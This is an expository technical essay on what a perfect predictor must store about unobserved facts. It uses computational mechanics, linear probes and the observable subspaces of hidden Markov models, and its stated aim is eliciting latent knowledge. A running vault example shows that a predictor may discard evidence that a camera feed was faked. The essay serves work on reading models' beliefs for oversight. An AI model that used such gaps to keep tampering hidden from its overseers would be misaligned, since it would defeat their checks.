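# What optimal prediction does and does not guarantee about unobserved facts

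## Prediction, hidden facts and the terms needed

A predictive model takes in a sequence of observations and gives probabilities for the observations still to come. A language model does this with tokens (words or pieces of words), and a video model does it with camera frames. If such a model predicts perfectly, what must it represent about things it never observes? The answer matters to anyone who hopes to read such facts from a model's internals, or to train the model to report them (the problem of eliciting latent knowledge), because the model may not represent a fact that never helped it predict. Even if the model does represent the fact, good predictions do not show in what form, or whether the model could state it.

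A model predicts perfectly, or optimally, when it gives every possible continuation exactly the probability it has given everything observed so far. Such a model is still wrong about half of fair coin tosses, but no other model with the same observations could do better on average.

### Past, future and hidden facts

For a camera fixed on a kitchen, the past, X, is every frame up to now, and the future, Y, is every frame after that. A hidden fact, Z, is a feature of the world that is not among the observations, such as whether the milk in the closed fridge has gone sour.

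Hidden facts can matter a lot to prediction. If somebody is going to pour that milk tomorrow and grimace, its sourness changes the probabilities of tomorrow's frames, and the past holds evidence about it, since the carton was put away twelve days ago. But if the family poured the milk down the sink this morning, hardly anything the camera records from now on depends on whether it was sour, so a predictor can ignore its sourness with almost no loss of accuracy.

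A predictor rarely needs the entire past and can work from a summary, meaning any function of the past, such as the latest frame or the number of days since the carton went in. A summary is sufficient for prediction when it gives the same probabilities for the whole future as the past itself. For repeated tosses of a coin that the predictor knows to be fair, an empty summary is sufficient, because earlier tosses do not change the probabilities of later ones. If the coin's bias is unknown, the number of heads and the number of tails are sufficient, and knowing the order of the tosses does not improve the prediction.

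### Log loss, entropy and mutual information

The standard score for a probabilistic forecast is log loss. For each observation, the loss is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the predictor had given to what happened. The loss is 1 bit if p was 1/2 and 2 bits if p was 1/4. If the predictor was certain, the loss is zero when it was right and infinite when it was wrong.

Entropy is the average log loss of a forecaster who uses the true probabilities. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, write it for a variable A as

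H(A) = −Σ P(a) log₂ P(a),

with the sum running over the values that A can take. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads three times in four about 0.81 bits, and a two-headed coin 0.

If a coin lands heads 3/4 of the time, a forecast of 1/2 has an average log loss of 1 bit per toss, and a forecast of 9/10 heads has about 0.94. Only the true probability, 3/4, gives the lowest average, about 0.81 bits. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains that a forecaster scored by such a rule expects to do best by reporting the probabilities it really holds. Training on log loss therefore pushes a model towards true probabilities and not merely towards good guesses.

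Mutual information measures how much one variable tells about another:

I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B),

where H(A|B) is the average uncertainty left in A once B is known. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin behind a screen and a helper calls out the result, wrongly one time in ten. Before the call a listener lacks 1 bit. Afterwards the listener lacks about 0.47 bits, so the call carries about 0.53 bits about the coin. A helper who shouts at random carries none.

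In his notes *Prediction Processes; Markovian (and Conceivably Causal) Representations of Stochastic Processes* (2016), Shalizi calls a summary of the past predictively sufficient when I(summary;Y) = I(X;Y), meaning that the summary keeps all the information the past X contains about the future Y.

### Hidden Markov models and belief states

Exact claims about hidden facts are easier to make in a world where all of those facts are written down, and a hidden Markov model is a small world of this kind. It has an unseen state, R, which changes at random from step to step and emits one observable symbol each time. For each current state, symbol and next state, the model gives the probability of emitting that symbol and moving to that next state. These probabilities specify the model completely.

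*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses an example called the Zero-One-Random process, which cycles through three states forever. It emits a 0 in the first state, a 1 in the second, and a 0 or a 1 with equal probability in the third. An observer sees the digits but not the state.

The belief state is the list of probabilities of the hidden states given the past. Before any digit arrives, an observer who knows the rules gives each state 1/3. Now a 0 appears. The first state would certainly have produced it, and would have moved on to the second state, so the second state receives a weight of 1/3. The third state would have produced it half the time and gone back to the first, which receives 1/6. The second state cannot emit a 0 at all. Dividing both weights by their total, 1/2, gives the new belief: 1/3 for the first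 state and 2/3 for the second. Each further digit calls for the same step. Here is where a few short pasts lead:

| Digits seen | P(first state) | P(second state) | P(third state) | P(next digit is 0) | P(digit after next is 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, then 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, then 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

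Three of these four belief states give the same prediction for the next digit, as Shai and colleagues point out, but different predictions for the one after it. The definition of sufficiency therefore has to cover the whole future, because a summary can contain enough information to predict the next symbol but too little to predict the one after it.

The calculation assumes the rules of the process are known. Learning those rules from the digits alone is a separate task, called identification, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other.

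### Causal states, and a process with two of them

Belief states require somebody to have posited a hidden model first. Computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that grew up among physicists, defines its states from the observations alone. Call two pasts x and x′ equivalent when

P(Y | X = x) = P(Y | X = x′)

for every possible future. The causal state, S, is the class of all pasts equivalent to the one that occurred. Shalizi and Crutchfield suggest picturing the classes as the end of a process of splitting: group together all pasts that agree about the next symbol, split the groups by what they imply about the next two, then the next three, and go on until no longer stretch of future splits anything further.

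The word "causal" follows physicists' usage, which Shalizi concedes in his notes is loose. The construction describes what will probably follow a past, not what would follow if someone intervened. The classes also depend on what one chooses to observe, and Shalizi and Moore base their whole argument in *What Is a Macrostate?* on this point. With a microphone added to the kitchen, some pasts that were equivalent for the camera alone may no longer be equivalent.

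The simplest useful example is a process that emits only 0s and 1s. A 0 is always followed by a 1. After a 1, a fair coin flip decides the next symbol. A typical stretch is 1 1 0 1 0 1 1 1 0 1.

Every past that ends in 1 gives the same probabilities for the whole future, and so does every past that ends in 0. The two sets of probabilities differ, because a 1 is certain after a 0 but has probability 1/2 after a 1. The process therefore has two causal states. In the long run it spends two thirds of its time in the state "last symbol was 1", where even a perfect predictor has an expected log loss of 1 bit on the next symbol, and one third in the state "last symbol was 0", where the loss is zero. The average loss is 2/3 of a bit per symbol, and no predictor can average less.

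A minimal predictor stores only the causal state, which is the smallest sufficient summary of any process by theorems of computational mechanics. Here, the causal state is the last symbol. The predictor does not record whether the symbol ten steps back was a 0, or whether the present run of 1s has lasted three steps or three hundred. It also stores nothing about the coin being flipped, which could be copper or silver without affecting the symbols.

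A second predictor stores the number of 1s since the last 0. That count determines the last symbol (a count of zero means a 0), so the second predictor predicts exactly as well as the first. The two have the same log loss, although the second stores more information about the past than the task requires.

### Activations, linear probes and R-squared

In a neural network, the summary must be somewhere in the activations, the lists of numbers that the network's layers compute from an input. These numbers are unlabelled, and researchers usually read them with a linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. The experimenter runs the network on many inputs for which the value of some variable is known and records the activations a at a chosen point in the network. Then, without changing the network, the experimenter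 fits weights w and a constant c so that w·a + c comes as close as possible to the known value.

When the variable is a number, such as one of the probabilities in a belief state, the common measure of success is R-squared:

R² = 1 − (sum of the probe's squared errors) / (sum of squared distances of the true values from their mean).

If the true values are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and the probe returns 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the squared errors sum to 0.02 and the squared distances from the mean sum to 0.18, so R² is about 0.89. A perfect probe scores 1 and one that always returns the mean scores 0, though a bad probe can score below 0 on fresh data. Testing on fresh data matters because a probe with thousands of weights can fit almost any data it was trained on. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) fit their probes on a fifth of the positions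 in a sequence and score them on the rest.

A probe's high R² is evidence only about the variable the experimenter chose. After the Zero-One-Random process emits 1 and then 0, the correct belief is an even split between its first and second states. A probe that returns exactly this split has read the belief state without error, but its output doesn't identify which state the process is in, because the past digits don't determine it.

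Low scores are harder to interpret, because a linear probe can miss information that is present in a form it cannot easily read. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the same picture written as hexadecimal code. The code holds at least as much information, but a person could quickly recognise the lion only from the photograph. A more powerful probe might find what a linear one misses, but it may also memorise its training examples. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews this worry, since the score would then describe the probe more than the network.

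### Present, used, believed

Researchers often conclude that a model "knows Z" because a probe can read Z from its activations. This inference involves at least three unstated claims.

The weakest claim is that the activations carry some information about Z, or I(Z;activations) > 0. Belinkov describes training a probe as a way to estimate this quantity. The claim is easy to satisfy. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), which sorts the meanings of "representation" across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, notes that in the most permissive sense a person's heart rate represents how excited they are.

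A stronger claim is that the model uses the information, meaning that its output would change if the information in its state changed. In the predictor that counts 1s, a probe could read the count perfectly from the state. Changing that count from 3 to 7 changes none of the predictions, but changing it from 3 to 0 raises the predicted probability of a 1 from 1/2 to 1. The predictor therefore uses only whether the count is zero. A probe score can't show this because a probe only reads the state, so finding out requires an intervention that changes the state and measures the effect on the output.

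Belief asks for more again, and there is less agreement about how much. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- accuracy: what one decodes is mostly true on questions where the model ought to be right;
- coherence: the answers fit together across negations, combinations and rephrasings;
- uniformity: the same decoding works for cities as well as for arithmetic;
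- use: the state guides what the model puts out.

The counting predictor meets the last of these for the last symbol, but hardly anyone would say that it believes the last symbol was a 0. It has no other propositions for that one to cohere with.

Some researchers study belief through behavior. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a single underlying belief would predict a model's different outputs, and leaves open whether belief requires any particular kind of internal state. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) suggests that, for people as well as models, many slightly different propositions could describe one belief, and there may be no deeper fact about which one is right.

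The technical term "belief state" makes these distinctions easier to confuse. It refers to a set of probabilities that anyone can calculate by hand from a hidden Markov model and a string of symbols. If a probe finds those probabilities in a network's activations, that is evidence that the information is present. Even a very accurate probe does not establish whether the network uses the probabilities or believes anything.

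## What an optimal predictor's state keeps and what it may forget

A probe can find only what a network's state contains, so it helps to know what a predictor must store. Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that every optimal predictor of observations must store at least the causal state. Storing the causal state guarantees that a hidden fact is preserved only if that fact must be the same for all pasts in the same causal state, and often it can differ.

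### Sufficient, minimal and unique

Write M for the summary of the past that some predictor keeps, and Y_L for the next L observations. For every M and every L,

H(Y_L | M) ≥ H(Y_L | S).

No summary of the past leaves less uncertainty about the future than the causal state does. A predictor computes its summary M from the past X, so M can't contain more information about the future Y_L than X does, and H(Y_L | M) is at least H(Y_L | X). By construction, the causal state S gives the same probabilities for the future as X does, so H(Y_L | S) equals H(Y_L | X) and S is sufficient for prediction.

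An optimal predictor has to keep the causal states distinct. In the process of 0s and 1s in which a 1 always follows a 0, for example, a predictor that merges the two causal states can do no better than forecast a 1 with probability 2/3 every time. Its average loss rises from 0.67 to 0.92 bits per symbol.

The loss rises because a mixture of two different distributions always has more entropy than the two have on average. This is true for any process, so each state of an optimal predictor contains pasts from only one causal state, apart from pasts that have probability zero. Shalizi and Crutchfield call this the refinement lemma. It means that S = g(M) for some function g.

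Minimality follows almost at once. A function of a variable never has more entropy than the variable, so

H(S) ≤ H(M)

for every optimal predictor. In the example, H(S) is 0.92 bits. The predictor that counts the 1s since the last 0 stores 2.25 bits on average, because its counts of one, two, three and so on divide up a single causal state to no purpose. If an optimal predictor stores exactly H(S) bits, then M and S determine each other. In that sense the minimal predictor is unique, since any two differ only in how they label their states (and, again, on pasts that never occur).

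An optimal predictor may have to store more information than the past reveals about the future. In the example, past and future share only 0.25 bits, yet no optimal predictor can store less than 0.92 bits. Shalizi and Crutchfield show that I(X;Y) is never more than H(S), and that the two are equal only if the present causal state could be determined with certainty from the whole future. In the example it often can't be, because although a future that begins with 0 must have followed a 1, a future that begins with 1 is equally likely to have followed a 0 or a 1. The predictor still needs the last symbol because it has to make its forecast before the next one arrives.

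A minimal predictor also never needs the information about the past that it has discarded, at least for prediction. Its current causal state and the next symbol determine its next causal state, because two pasts that give the same probabilities for the whole future still do so after the same symbol is added to each.

Even a minimal optimal predictor can be large, and much more complex than the machine that generates the observations. *Information Symmetries in Irreversible Processes* (Ellison, Mahoney and colleagues, 2011) mentions a hidden Markov model with two hidden states and infinitely many causal states. An observer is usually unsure which hidden state the model is in, and different degrees of uncertainty can call for different predictions. *Agentic Information Theory* (2025) notes that the set of causal states may be finite, fractal or continuous, depending on the process.

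The theorems assume that symbols and time steps are discrete, the process is stationary (its statistics stay the same over time), the exact probabilities are available, and the predictor has no information besides the past. Shalizi and Crutchfield think several of these assumptions could be dropped. A year later, in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* (2000), they removed the restriction to time series. They take any input X and any output Y, and put two inputs in the same class when both give every output the same probability. The resulting classes are again the most compressed summary that loses no predictive information. The note omits the full proofs, but the argument about mixtures carries over because it never relied on X coming before Y in a long sequence.

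### A floor without a ceiling

All of these results concern Y. The hidden fact Z appears neither in the theorems nor in their proofs.

Sufficiency therefore sets a minimum on what an optimal predictor stores, but no maximum. An optimal predictor may store the entire past, and its state then holds everything the past implies about every hidden fact. The minimal predictor may hold much less. Both get the same log loss on every sequence, so you can't tell them apart by their scores.

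Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that a predictor judged only on the next L observations can store less than the causal state, because it can merge, without penalty, pasts whose predictions differ only beyond those L observations.

A limit on memory can push a predictor below the floor as well. The information bottleneck, a method due to Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, looks for the summary that minimises

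I(M;X) − β I(M;Y),

where the number β sets how much a bit of predictive information is worth compared with a bit of storage. As Shalizi and Crutchfield explain, this method will give up 1/β bits of prediction to save one bit of storage. If β grows without limit, the method should arrive at the causal states. At any finite β it may also merge pasts that differ slightly in what they predict, and a fact with only a faint influence on the future can disappear from the summary.

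A summary that drops some information about the past cannot serve every purpose. Federici, Dutta and colleagues (2020) prove in *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck* that if a summary discards any information about a discrete input, the input is informative about some variable on which the summary is completely uninformative. For tosses of a coin known to be fair, the minimal summary is empty, and the result of the first toss is one such variable. The proof constructs a variable to suit each summary, so in a given case it may be one that nobody cares about. Whether a predictor has lost a particular fact therefore has to be checked for that fact.

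### How much a minimal predictor loses about a hidden fact

The past carries I(X;Z) bits about a hidden fact Z, and the causal state carries I(S;Z). Because S is a function of X, anyone who has X gains nothing from S. The chain rule for mutual information then gives

I(X;Z) = I(X,S;Z) = I(S;Z) + I(X;Z|S).

A minimal predictor discards exactly I(X;Z|S) bits about Z, which is the information the past X still gives about Z once the causal state S is known. This is zero when all the pasts in each causal state give Z the same probability, and in a hidden Markov model a linear test can show that they do. Other optimal predictors discard at most this much, because their states always determine S.

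Often it is easier to think about the future than about causal states. Suppose the past would add nothing about Z for someone who had seen the whole future, or I(X;Z|Y) = 0. Then no optimal predictor loses anything about Z. The proof is one line:

I(X;Z|M) ≤ I(X;Y,Z|M) = I(X;Y|M) + I(X;Z|Y,M) ≤ 0 + I(X;Z|Y) = 0.

The term I(X;Y|M) is zero because M is sufficient. The last inequality holds because M is a function of X, so conditioning on M cannot increase the information X provides.

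Federici and colleagues prove the same result for two photographs of one object, taken from different angles, and a label for the object. If the first photograph adds no information about the label beyond what the second provides, then any summary of the first that is sufficient for the second is also sufficient for the label. The first photograph corresponds to the past in the result above, the second to the future, and the label to Z.

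The condition holds whenever future observations are certain to settle the fact. Suppose somebody will definitely taste the milk on camera tomorrow, and their reaction will clearly show whether it is sour. An optimal predictor of the kitchen must then hold, today, everything that past frames imply about whether the milk is sour, because otherwise it could not give the right probabilities for tomorrow's frames.

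The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the process of 0s and 1s comes from a machine with an internal switch that is up after a 0 and down after a 1. The switch's position is a hidden fact that is also the causal state, so every optimal predictor's state determines it exactly and the loss is zero. But someone who saw only the future would be uncertain about the switch by 0.67 bits on average, and the last symbol of the past would remove all of that uncertainty, so I(X;Z|Y) is 0.67 bits.

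Real predictors are never quite optimal. If one drops the assumption that M is sufficient, the same proof gives an inequality that covers them:

I(X;Z|M) ≤ I(X;Y|M) + I(X;Z|Y).

The first term on the right is the predictive information that M lacks, which better training can shrink towards zero. The second term depends only on the world and the choice of observations, so when it is large, this inequality doesn't guarantee that even a perfect predictor has kept Z.

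Contrastive learning offers a practical parallel from machine learning. It trains a network on pairs of views, such as two altered copies of one image, so that its representation keeps what the views have in common. *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning* (2022) finds that the result is approximately a minimal sufficient representation, and that it loses information that a later task needs but the two views don't share. The paper proposes increasing the mutual information between the representation and the input, so that the network stores more than its training task requires.

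### The vault: an alarm that stops mattering

A camera watches a vault that should contain a diamond. The feed may be real, or a thief may have taken the diamond and replaced the feed with a fake one that shows it still in place. An alarm can sound only at the start, with probability 0.9 if the feed is fake and 0.05 if it is real. The feed then continues forever, and every frame shows the diamond unless the feed is real and the diamond is gone.

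| Hidden state | Probability | With alarm | With silence | Every frame shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| honest camera, diamond present | 0.90 | 0.045 | 0.855 | diamond |
| honest camera, diamond gone | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | empty vault |
| fake feed, diamond gone | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.005 | diamond |

Suppose the alarm has sounded and the first frame shows the diamond. That frame rules out the middle row. The other two rows have equal weights of 0.045, so the probability that the diamond is really there is 50%. If the alarm stayed silent, the weights are 0.855 and 0.005, and the probability is 0.855/0.860, or 99.4%.

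An observer who cares about the diamond would treat these two situations very differently, but they are identical for prediction, because in both every later frame will show a diamond with probability 1. The two pasts therefore belong to one causal state. A minimal predictor stores that the feed shows a diamond, but not whether there was an alarm. Somebody who knew all the probabilities in the table and could read this state perfectly would put the probability that the diamond is there at 0.90/0.95, or 94.7%. That figure is correct on average over the two cases, but it is far too high after an alarm and somewhat too low after silence.

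The vault is not a stationary process, because the alarm can sound only at the start, so the version of the theorems for any input and output applies. The input is the alarm reading and the first frame, and the output is the rest of the feed.

The initial uncertainty about whether the diamond is there is 0.4690 bits. The past carries 0.3347 bits of information about this, and the causal state keeps 0.1864. The difference, 0.1483 bits, is I(X;Z|S), so a minimal predictor discards about 44% of what its observations revealed about the diamond.

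An optimal predictor has to keep the alarm reading until the first frame arrives, and then it may forget it. Until then, the reading helps predict the frame, because a fake feed never shows an empty vault. Compared with silence, an alarm raises the probability that the first frame shows a diamond from 94.8% to 97.3%, but lowers the probability that there really is a diamond from 94.2% to 48.6%. The reading provides about 0.001 bits of information about the first frame and about 0.087 bits about the diamond. The predictor has to keep it for that one step only because of the 0.001 bits.

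The result reverses if there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a guard will later open the vault and report by radio what is inside, and the predictor has to predict the radio as well. The probability of hearing that the vault is empty is then 1 in 2,000 after an alarm and a picture of the diamond, but about 1 in 170,000 after silence and the same picture. Because the two pasts give different probabilities for the future, they belong to different causal states, and every optimal predictor must remember the alarm until the time for the guard's visit has passed. The information lost about the diamond drops from 0.148 bits to zero.

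Because the guard almost never comes, the past still adds to what the future reveals about the diamond, but here too an optimal predictor's state loses nothing. A predictor that forgot the alarm would lose only about 0.00015 bits of predictive information, but the same 0.148 bits about the diamond as before. An exactly optimal predictor must remember the alarm if there is any chance of inspection. For a trained network that is very good but not optimal, a chance this small may make no difference.

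### Four parts of the hidden state's entropy

The three hidden states of the vault have an entropy of 0.569 bits. How much of that could an observer ever learn, and when? Ellison and colleagues divide the entropy of a hidden Markov model's present state R into four parts:

H(R) = I(X;Y) + I(X;R|Y) + I(R;Y|X) + H(R|X,Y).

Physicists already called the first part excess entropy. Two of the other names, oracular information and gauge information, come from *Synchronization and Control in Intrinsic and Designed Computation* (Crutchfield, Ellison and colleagues, 2010). If we place the present just after the first frame, the parts for the vault are as follows.

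| Part | Formula | Where the information is available | Bits in the vault |
|---|---|---|---|
| excess entropy | I(X;Y) | in the past and in the future | 0.286 |
| crypticity | I(X;R\|Y) | in the past only | 0.148 |
| oracular information | I(R;Y\|X) | in the future only | 0 |
| gauge information | H(R\|X,Y) | in neither | 0.134 |

(The parts add up to 0.569 before rounding.) Ellison and colleagues work with stationary processes, and the vault is not stationary. But the equation requires only that past and future be independent given the hidden state, which is true in the vault because the hidden state determines every frame.

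The rest of the feed shows a diamond with probability 0.95 and an empty vault with probability 0.05, and the first frame reveals which. The excess entropy is therefore the entropy of a 95/5 split, which is 0.286 bits. Because the first frame determines all later frames, they add no information about the hidden state, so the oracular information is zero.

To find the remaining two parts, we can start with someone who sees the feed but doesn't know whether the alarm sounded. If the feed shows an empty vault, this person knows the hidden state. If it shows a diamond, the odds are 94.7% to 5.3%, which leaves 0.297 bits of uncertainty. The average over both cases is 0.2826 bits. Suppose this person then learns the alarm reading. In 9% of all cases, the alarm sounds and the feed shows a diamond, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. In 86%, the alarm is silent and the feed shows a diamond, which leaves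 only 0.052 bits. The average is now 0.1343 bits, which is the gauge information that no amount of watching would remove. The crypticity is the other 0.1483 bits, which the alarm reading removed.

These proportions depend on which moment is taken as the present. One step earlier, after the alarm reading and before the first frame, past and future share only about 0.001 bits, and 0.285 bits are oracular and will arrive in the first frame. The gauge information is 0.134 bits at both moments.

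The crypticity of a hidden state has a portion that the causal state retains and a portion that it discards. In the vault, the crypticity is exactly the information that a minimal predictor discards. The retained portion is zero there only because the future frames reveal the causal state completely. The machine with the switch has a crypticity of 0.67 bits, and an optimal predictor has to keep all of it because the switch position is itself the causal state.

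If the hidden state is the causal state itself, the oracular and gauge parts vanish, as Ellison and colleagues note. The past determines the causal state, so the future adds no information about it, and no part of it is left undetermined by the past and future together. Only a hidden state posited independently, such as the contents of a vault, can have a part that the observations never reveal.

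### Unknowable, forgettable and forced

For a single hidden fact, a simpler division is more useful:

H(Z) = I(S;Z) + I(X;Z|S) + H(Z|X).

Every optimal predictor's state must contain the first term. The past also contains the middle term, but an optimal predictor may keep or drop it without affecting its score. The past does not determine the last term, so no predictor can know it at that moment, however much it stores.

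Two more facts help to separate the kinds. Suppose that the alarm's battery goes flat when the alarm sounds and not otherwise, and that a coin lies under the diamond's pedestal, heads or tails with equal probability. With the present again just after the first frame, the bits divide like this:

| Hidden fact | Total | Forced | Forgettable | Unknowable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the diamond is gone and the camera honest | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0 | 0 |
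| the diamond is in the vault | 0.469 | 0.186 | 0.148 | 0.134 |
| the feed is fake | 0.286 | 0.004 | 0.148 | 0.134 |
| the alarm's battery is flat | 0.445 | 0.001 | 0.444 | 0 |
| the coin shows heads | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An optimal predictor's state must record the theft in front of an honest camera, because only the theft changes what the camera shows. The state can omit almost all information about the battery, and a minimal predictor's does, although the battery's state can be determined with certainty from a memory of the alarm. No predictor has any information about the coin, however large its memory.

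Most facts that people care about will probably look more like the diamond, with a share in each column. The diamond's forced share comes mainly from the open theft, because a predictor that must register an empty vault also registers that the diamond is gone. The forced share of "the feed is fake" is much smaller. The past carries 0.152 bits about whether somebody has tampered with the camera, and an optimal predictor must keep only 0.004 of them.

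Which column a fact belongs in also depends on what is observed. A second camera behind the pedestal would make the coin knowable, and if that camera were to keep showing the coin in future frames, the coin would be forced. If the guard might visit, all the forgettable information about the diamond moves to the forced column. If no visit is possible, a network that remembers the alarm forever and one that forgets it after a single frame make identical predictions. Only experiments on trained networks can show which kind training tends to produce.

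## How to test whether predictions fix a hidden fact

A minimal predictor loses no information about a hidden fact when all the pasts in each causal state give that fact the same probability. There are infinitely many pasts, so nobody can check them one by one. For a hidden Markov model with finitely many states, linear algebra reduces the check to a short calculation.

### Predictions as products of matrices

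Put the hidden states in a fixed order and write the belief state as a row vector b. For each symbol x, let T(x) be the square matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a system in state i emits x and moves to state j. Let **1** be a column of ones. The probability that the next symbols will be x₁, x₂, …, x_k, which together form a word w, is then

P(w | past) = b T(x₁) T(x₂) … T(x_k) **1** = b T(w) **1**.

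Each matrix moves the system one step and keeps only the transitions that emit the right symbol. Multiplying by the column of ones adds up the remaining probability.

For the Zero-One-Random process, with rows separated by semicolons,

T(0) = [0 1 0; 0 0 0; ½ 0 0] and T(1) = [0 0 0; 0 0 1; ½ 0 0].

Multiplying the initial belief (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) by T(0) gives (1/6, 1/3, 0), the same weights as in the earlier calculation by hand. These weights sum to 1/2, which is the probability that the next digit is a 0. Dividing each weight by 1/2 gives the new belief.

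One can also multiply from the right. The column T(w)**1** has one entry for each hidden state, the probability that w comes next if the system is in that state now. Littman, Sutton and Singh (2002), in *Predictive Representations of State*, call it the outcome vector of w. Every prediction is the dot product of a belief determined by the past and an outcome vector determined by the word.

The observable subspace consists of all linear combinations of outcome vectors, for words of every length. It includes **1**, the outcome vector of the empty word. Two beliefs b and b′ give every word the same probability exactly when

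(b − b′) · T(w)**1** = 0 for every w,

which means that their difference is orthogonal to the observable subspace. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, remark that this can happen with two different beliefs if the hidden model is larger than it needs to be. Ignoring all such differences leaves the smallest set of features that still predicts as well as possible.

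### A question as a vector

A column vector v can also represent a yes-or-no question about the hidden state, with a 1 for each state where the answer is yes and a 0 for the others. The probability of yes is then b·v. If the hidden state only partly determines the answer, the entries can be fractions that give the probability of yes in each state. If the question is what something is worth, the entries can be sums of money, and b·v is the expected value.

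Suppose v lies in the observable subspace. Then it is a combination of outcome vectors, v = c₁T(w₁)**1** + c₂T(w₂)**1** + …, and therefore

b·v = c₁P(w₁ | past) + c₂P(w₂ | past) + ….

The answer is a weighted sum of predictions. An optimal predictor's state determines all its predictions, so it also determines the answer, and the predictor can't have lost anything the past implied about the answer. Calculating the weights requires the matrices, which the predictor doesn't have to contain in readable form.

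If v lies outside the subspace, it is the sum of a part inside the subspace and a nonzero remainder n orthogonal to the subspace. The entries of n sum to zero because n is orthogonal to **1**. Take any belief b that gives every hidden state positive probability, and add εn to it, where ε is small and nonzero. The result is still a valid belief and makes the same predictions as b, but the answer changes by ε(n·v), which is not zero. So no function of the predictions, linear or nonlinear, can give the right answer for both beliefs.

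In filtering theory, which studies how to estimate a hidden state from noisy measurements, the questions that pass this test are called observable functions. *Duality for nonlinear filtering* (2022) defines a function of the hidden state as observable if it has the same average under any two beliefs that imply the same distribution of observations.

### Building the subspace one word at a time

The definition of the observable subspace mentions infinitely many words, but a finite search finds all of it:

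1. Start a list that contains only **1**.
2. Take a vector u from the list and a symbol x, and compute T(x)u. If the result is not a linear combination of vectors already in the list, add it.
3. Stop after trying every vector in the list with every symbol.

If u is the outcome vector of w, then T(x)u is the outcome vector of x followed by w, so the search lengthens words by adding to the front.

The search must stop because each new vector adds a dimension, and with n hidden states there are only n dimensions. The list therefore never holds more than n vectors, and none of its words has more than n − 1 symbols. Once the search stops, multiplying any listed vector by any T(x) gives a combination of listed vectors, so multiplying any combination of them does too. Longer words add nothing, because their vectors come from repeating these multiplications. Littman and colleagues use this argument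 for systems with actions. *Algebraic Reduction of Hidden Markov Models* (Grigoletto and Ticozzi, 2022) compares the corresponding result for hidden Markov models to the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, which expresses high powers of a matrix as combinations of lower ones.

A model with 100 hidden states and 50 symbols has 50⁹⁹ words of length 99, but the search needs at most 5,000 multiplications.

In the Zero-One-Random process, the search starts with (1, 1, 1). The outcome vector of the digit 0 is (1, 0, ½), which is independent of the first vector. The outcome vector of the digit 1 is (0, 1, ½), which is the difference of those two and so is not added to the list. Multiplying (1, 0, ½) by T(0) gives (0, 0, ½), the outcome vector of the word 00, which is independent of the two vectors on the list. With three independent vectors in three dimensions, the search ends, and every question about the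 hidden state passes the test.

In this process, the word 00 can occur only if the system is in the third state, and then with probability 1/2, so the probability of the third state is twice the predicted probability of 00. The probability of the first state equals the predicted probability of 01, and the probability of the second is twice that of 11. An optimal predictor of this process must therefore encode the complete belief state in some form.

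### The vault fails the test

In the vault, the hidden state never changes once the feed is running. With the states in the order "honest camera, diamond present", "honest camera, diamond gone" and "fake feed, diamond gone", the matrix for a frame showing a diamond is diagonal with entries 1, 0, 1, and the matrix for a frame showing an empty vault is diagonal with entries 0, 1, 0. The alarm is part of the past and affects only the belief at the start of the feed.

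The search starts with (1, 1, 1) and adds (1, 0, 1), the outcome vector of a diamond frame. The vector for an empty frame, (0, 1, 0), is the difference of these two. A second diamond frame gives (1, 0, 1) again, and a diamond frame followed by an empty one gives (0, 0, 0). The search stops with a two-dimensional space, which contains exactly the vectors whose first and third entries are equal.

| Question | v | In the subspace? | Answer after alarm and diamond frame | Answer after silence and diamond frame |
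|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the feed show a diamond? | (1, 0, 1) | yes | 100% | 100% |
| Has an honest camera lost its diamond? | (0, 1, 0) | yes | 0% | 0% |
| Is the diamond there? | (1, 0, 0) | no | 50% | 99.4% |
| Is the feed fake? | (0, 0, 1) | no | 50% | 0.6% |

The direction orthogonal to the subspace is (1, 0, −1). Moving probability from the first state to the third leaves every prediction unchanged but lowers the probability that the diamond is there. The belief is (0.5, 0, 0.5) after the alarm and (0.994, 0, 0.006) after silence, and the difference between the two is a multiple of (1, 0, −1).

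Looking at actual pasts was necessary here because a vector outside the subspace shows only that some pair of beliefs agrees on all predictions and disagrees about the answer. There may be no pasts that lead to such a pair. Without the alarm, for example, the initial belief is always (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), so the first state starts out 18 times as probable as the third. The frames can't change that ratio, since both states produce the same ones. Every past that shows a diamond now gives a 94.7% probability that the diamond is there. The question still lies outside the subspace, but a predictor that stores only "the feed shows a diamond" loses no information about the answer that the past contained.

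There is also a linear way to check this. Grigoletto and Ticozzi define the reachable subspace as all linear combinations of the vectors b₀T(w), where b₀ is a possible starting belief and w is a sequence of observations. The difference between any two beliefs that real pasts produce lies in this subspace. If the two beliefs also give the same predictions, their difference is orthogonal to the observable subspace. A question therefore passes for all real pasts if v is orthogonal to every vector that meets both conditions. Only the zero vector meets them without the alarm, but (1, 0, −1) also does when the alarm is included, and the diamond question fails.

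Failing this second check is not quite conclusive, because the reachable subspace contains combinations of beliefs that may not come from any single pair of pasts. The last step is to find two pasts that lead to the same predictions but different beliefs about the hidden fact.

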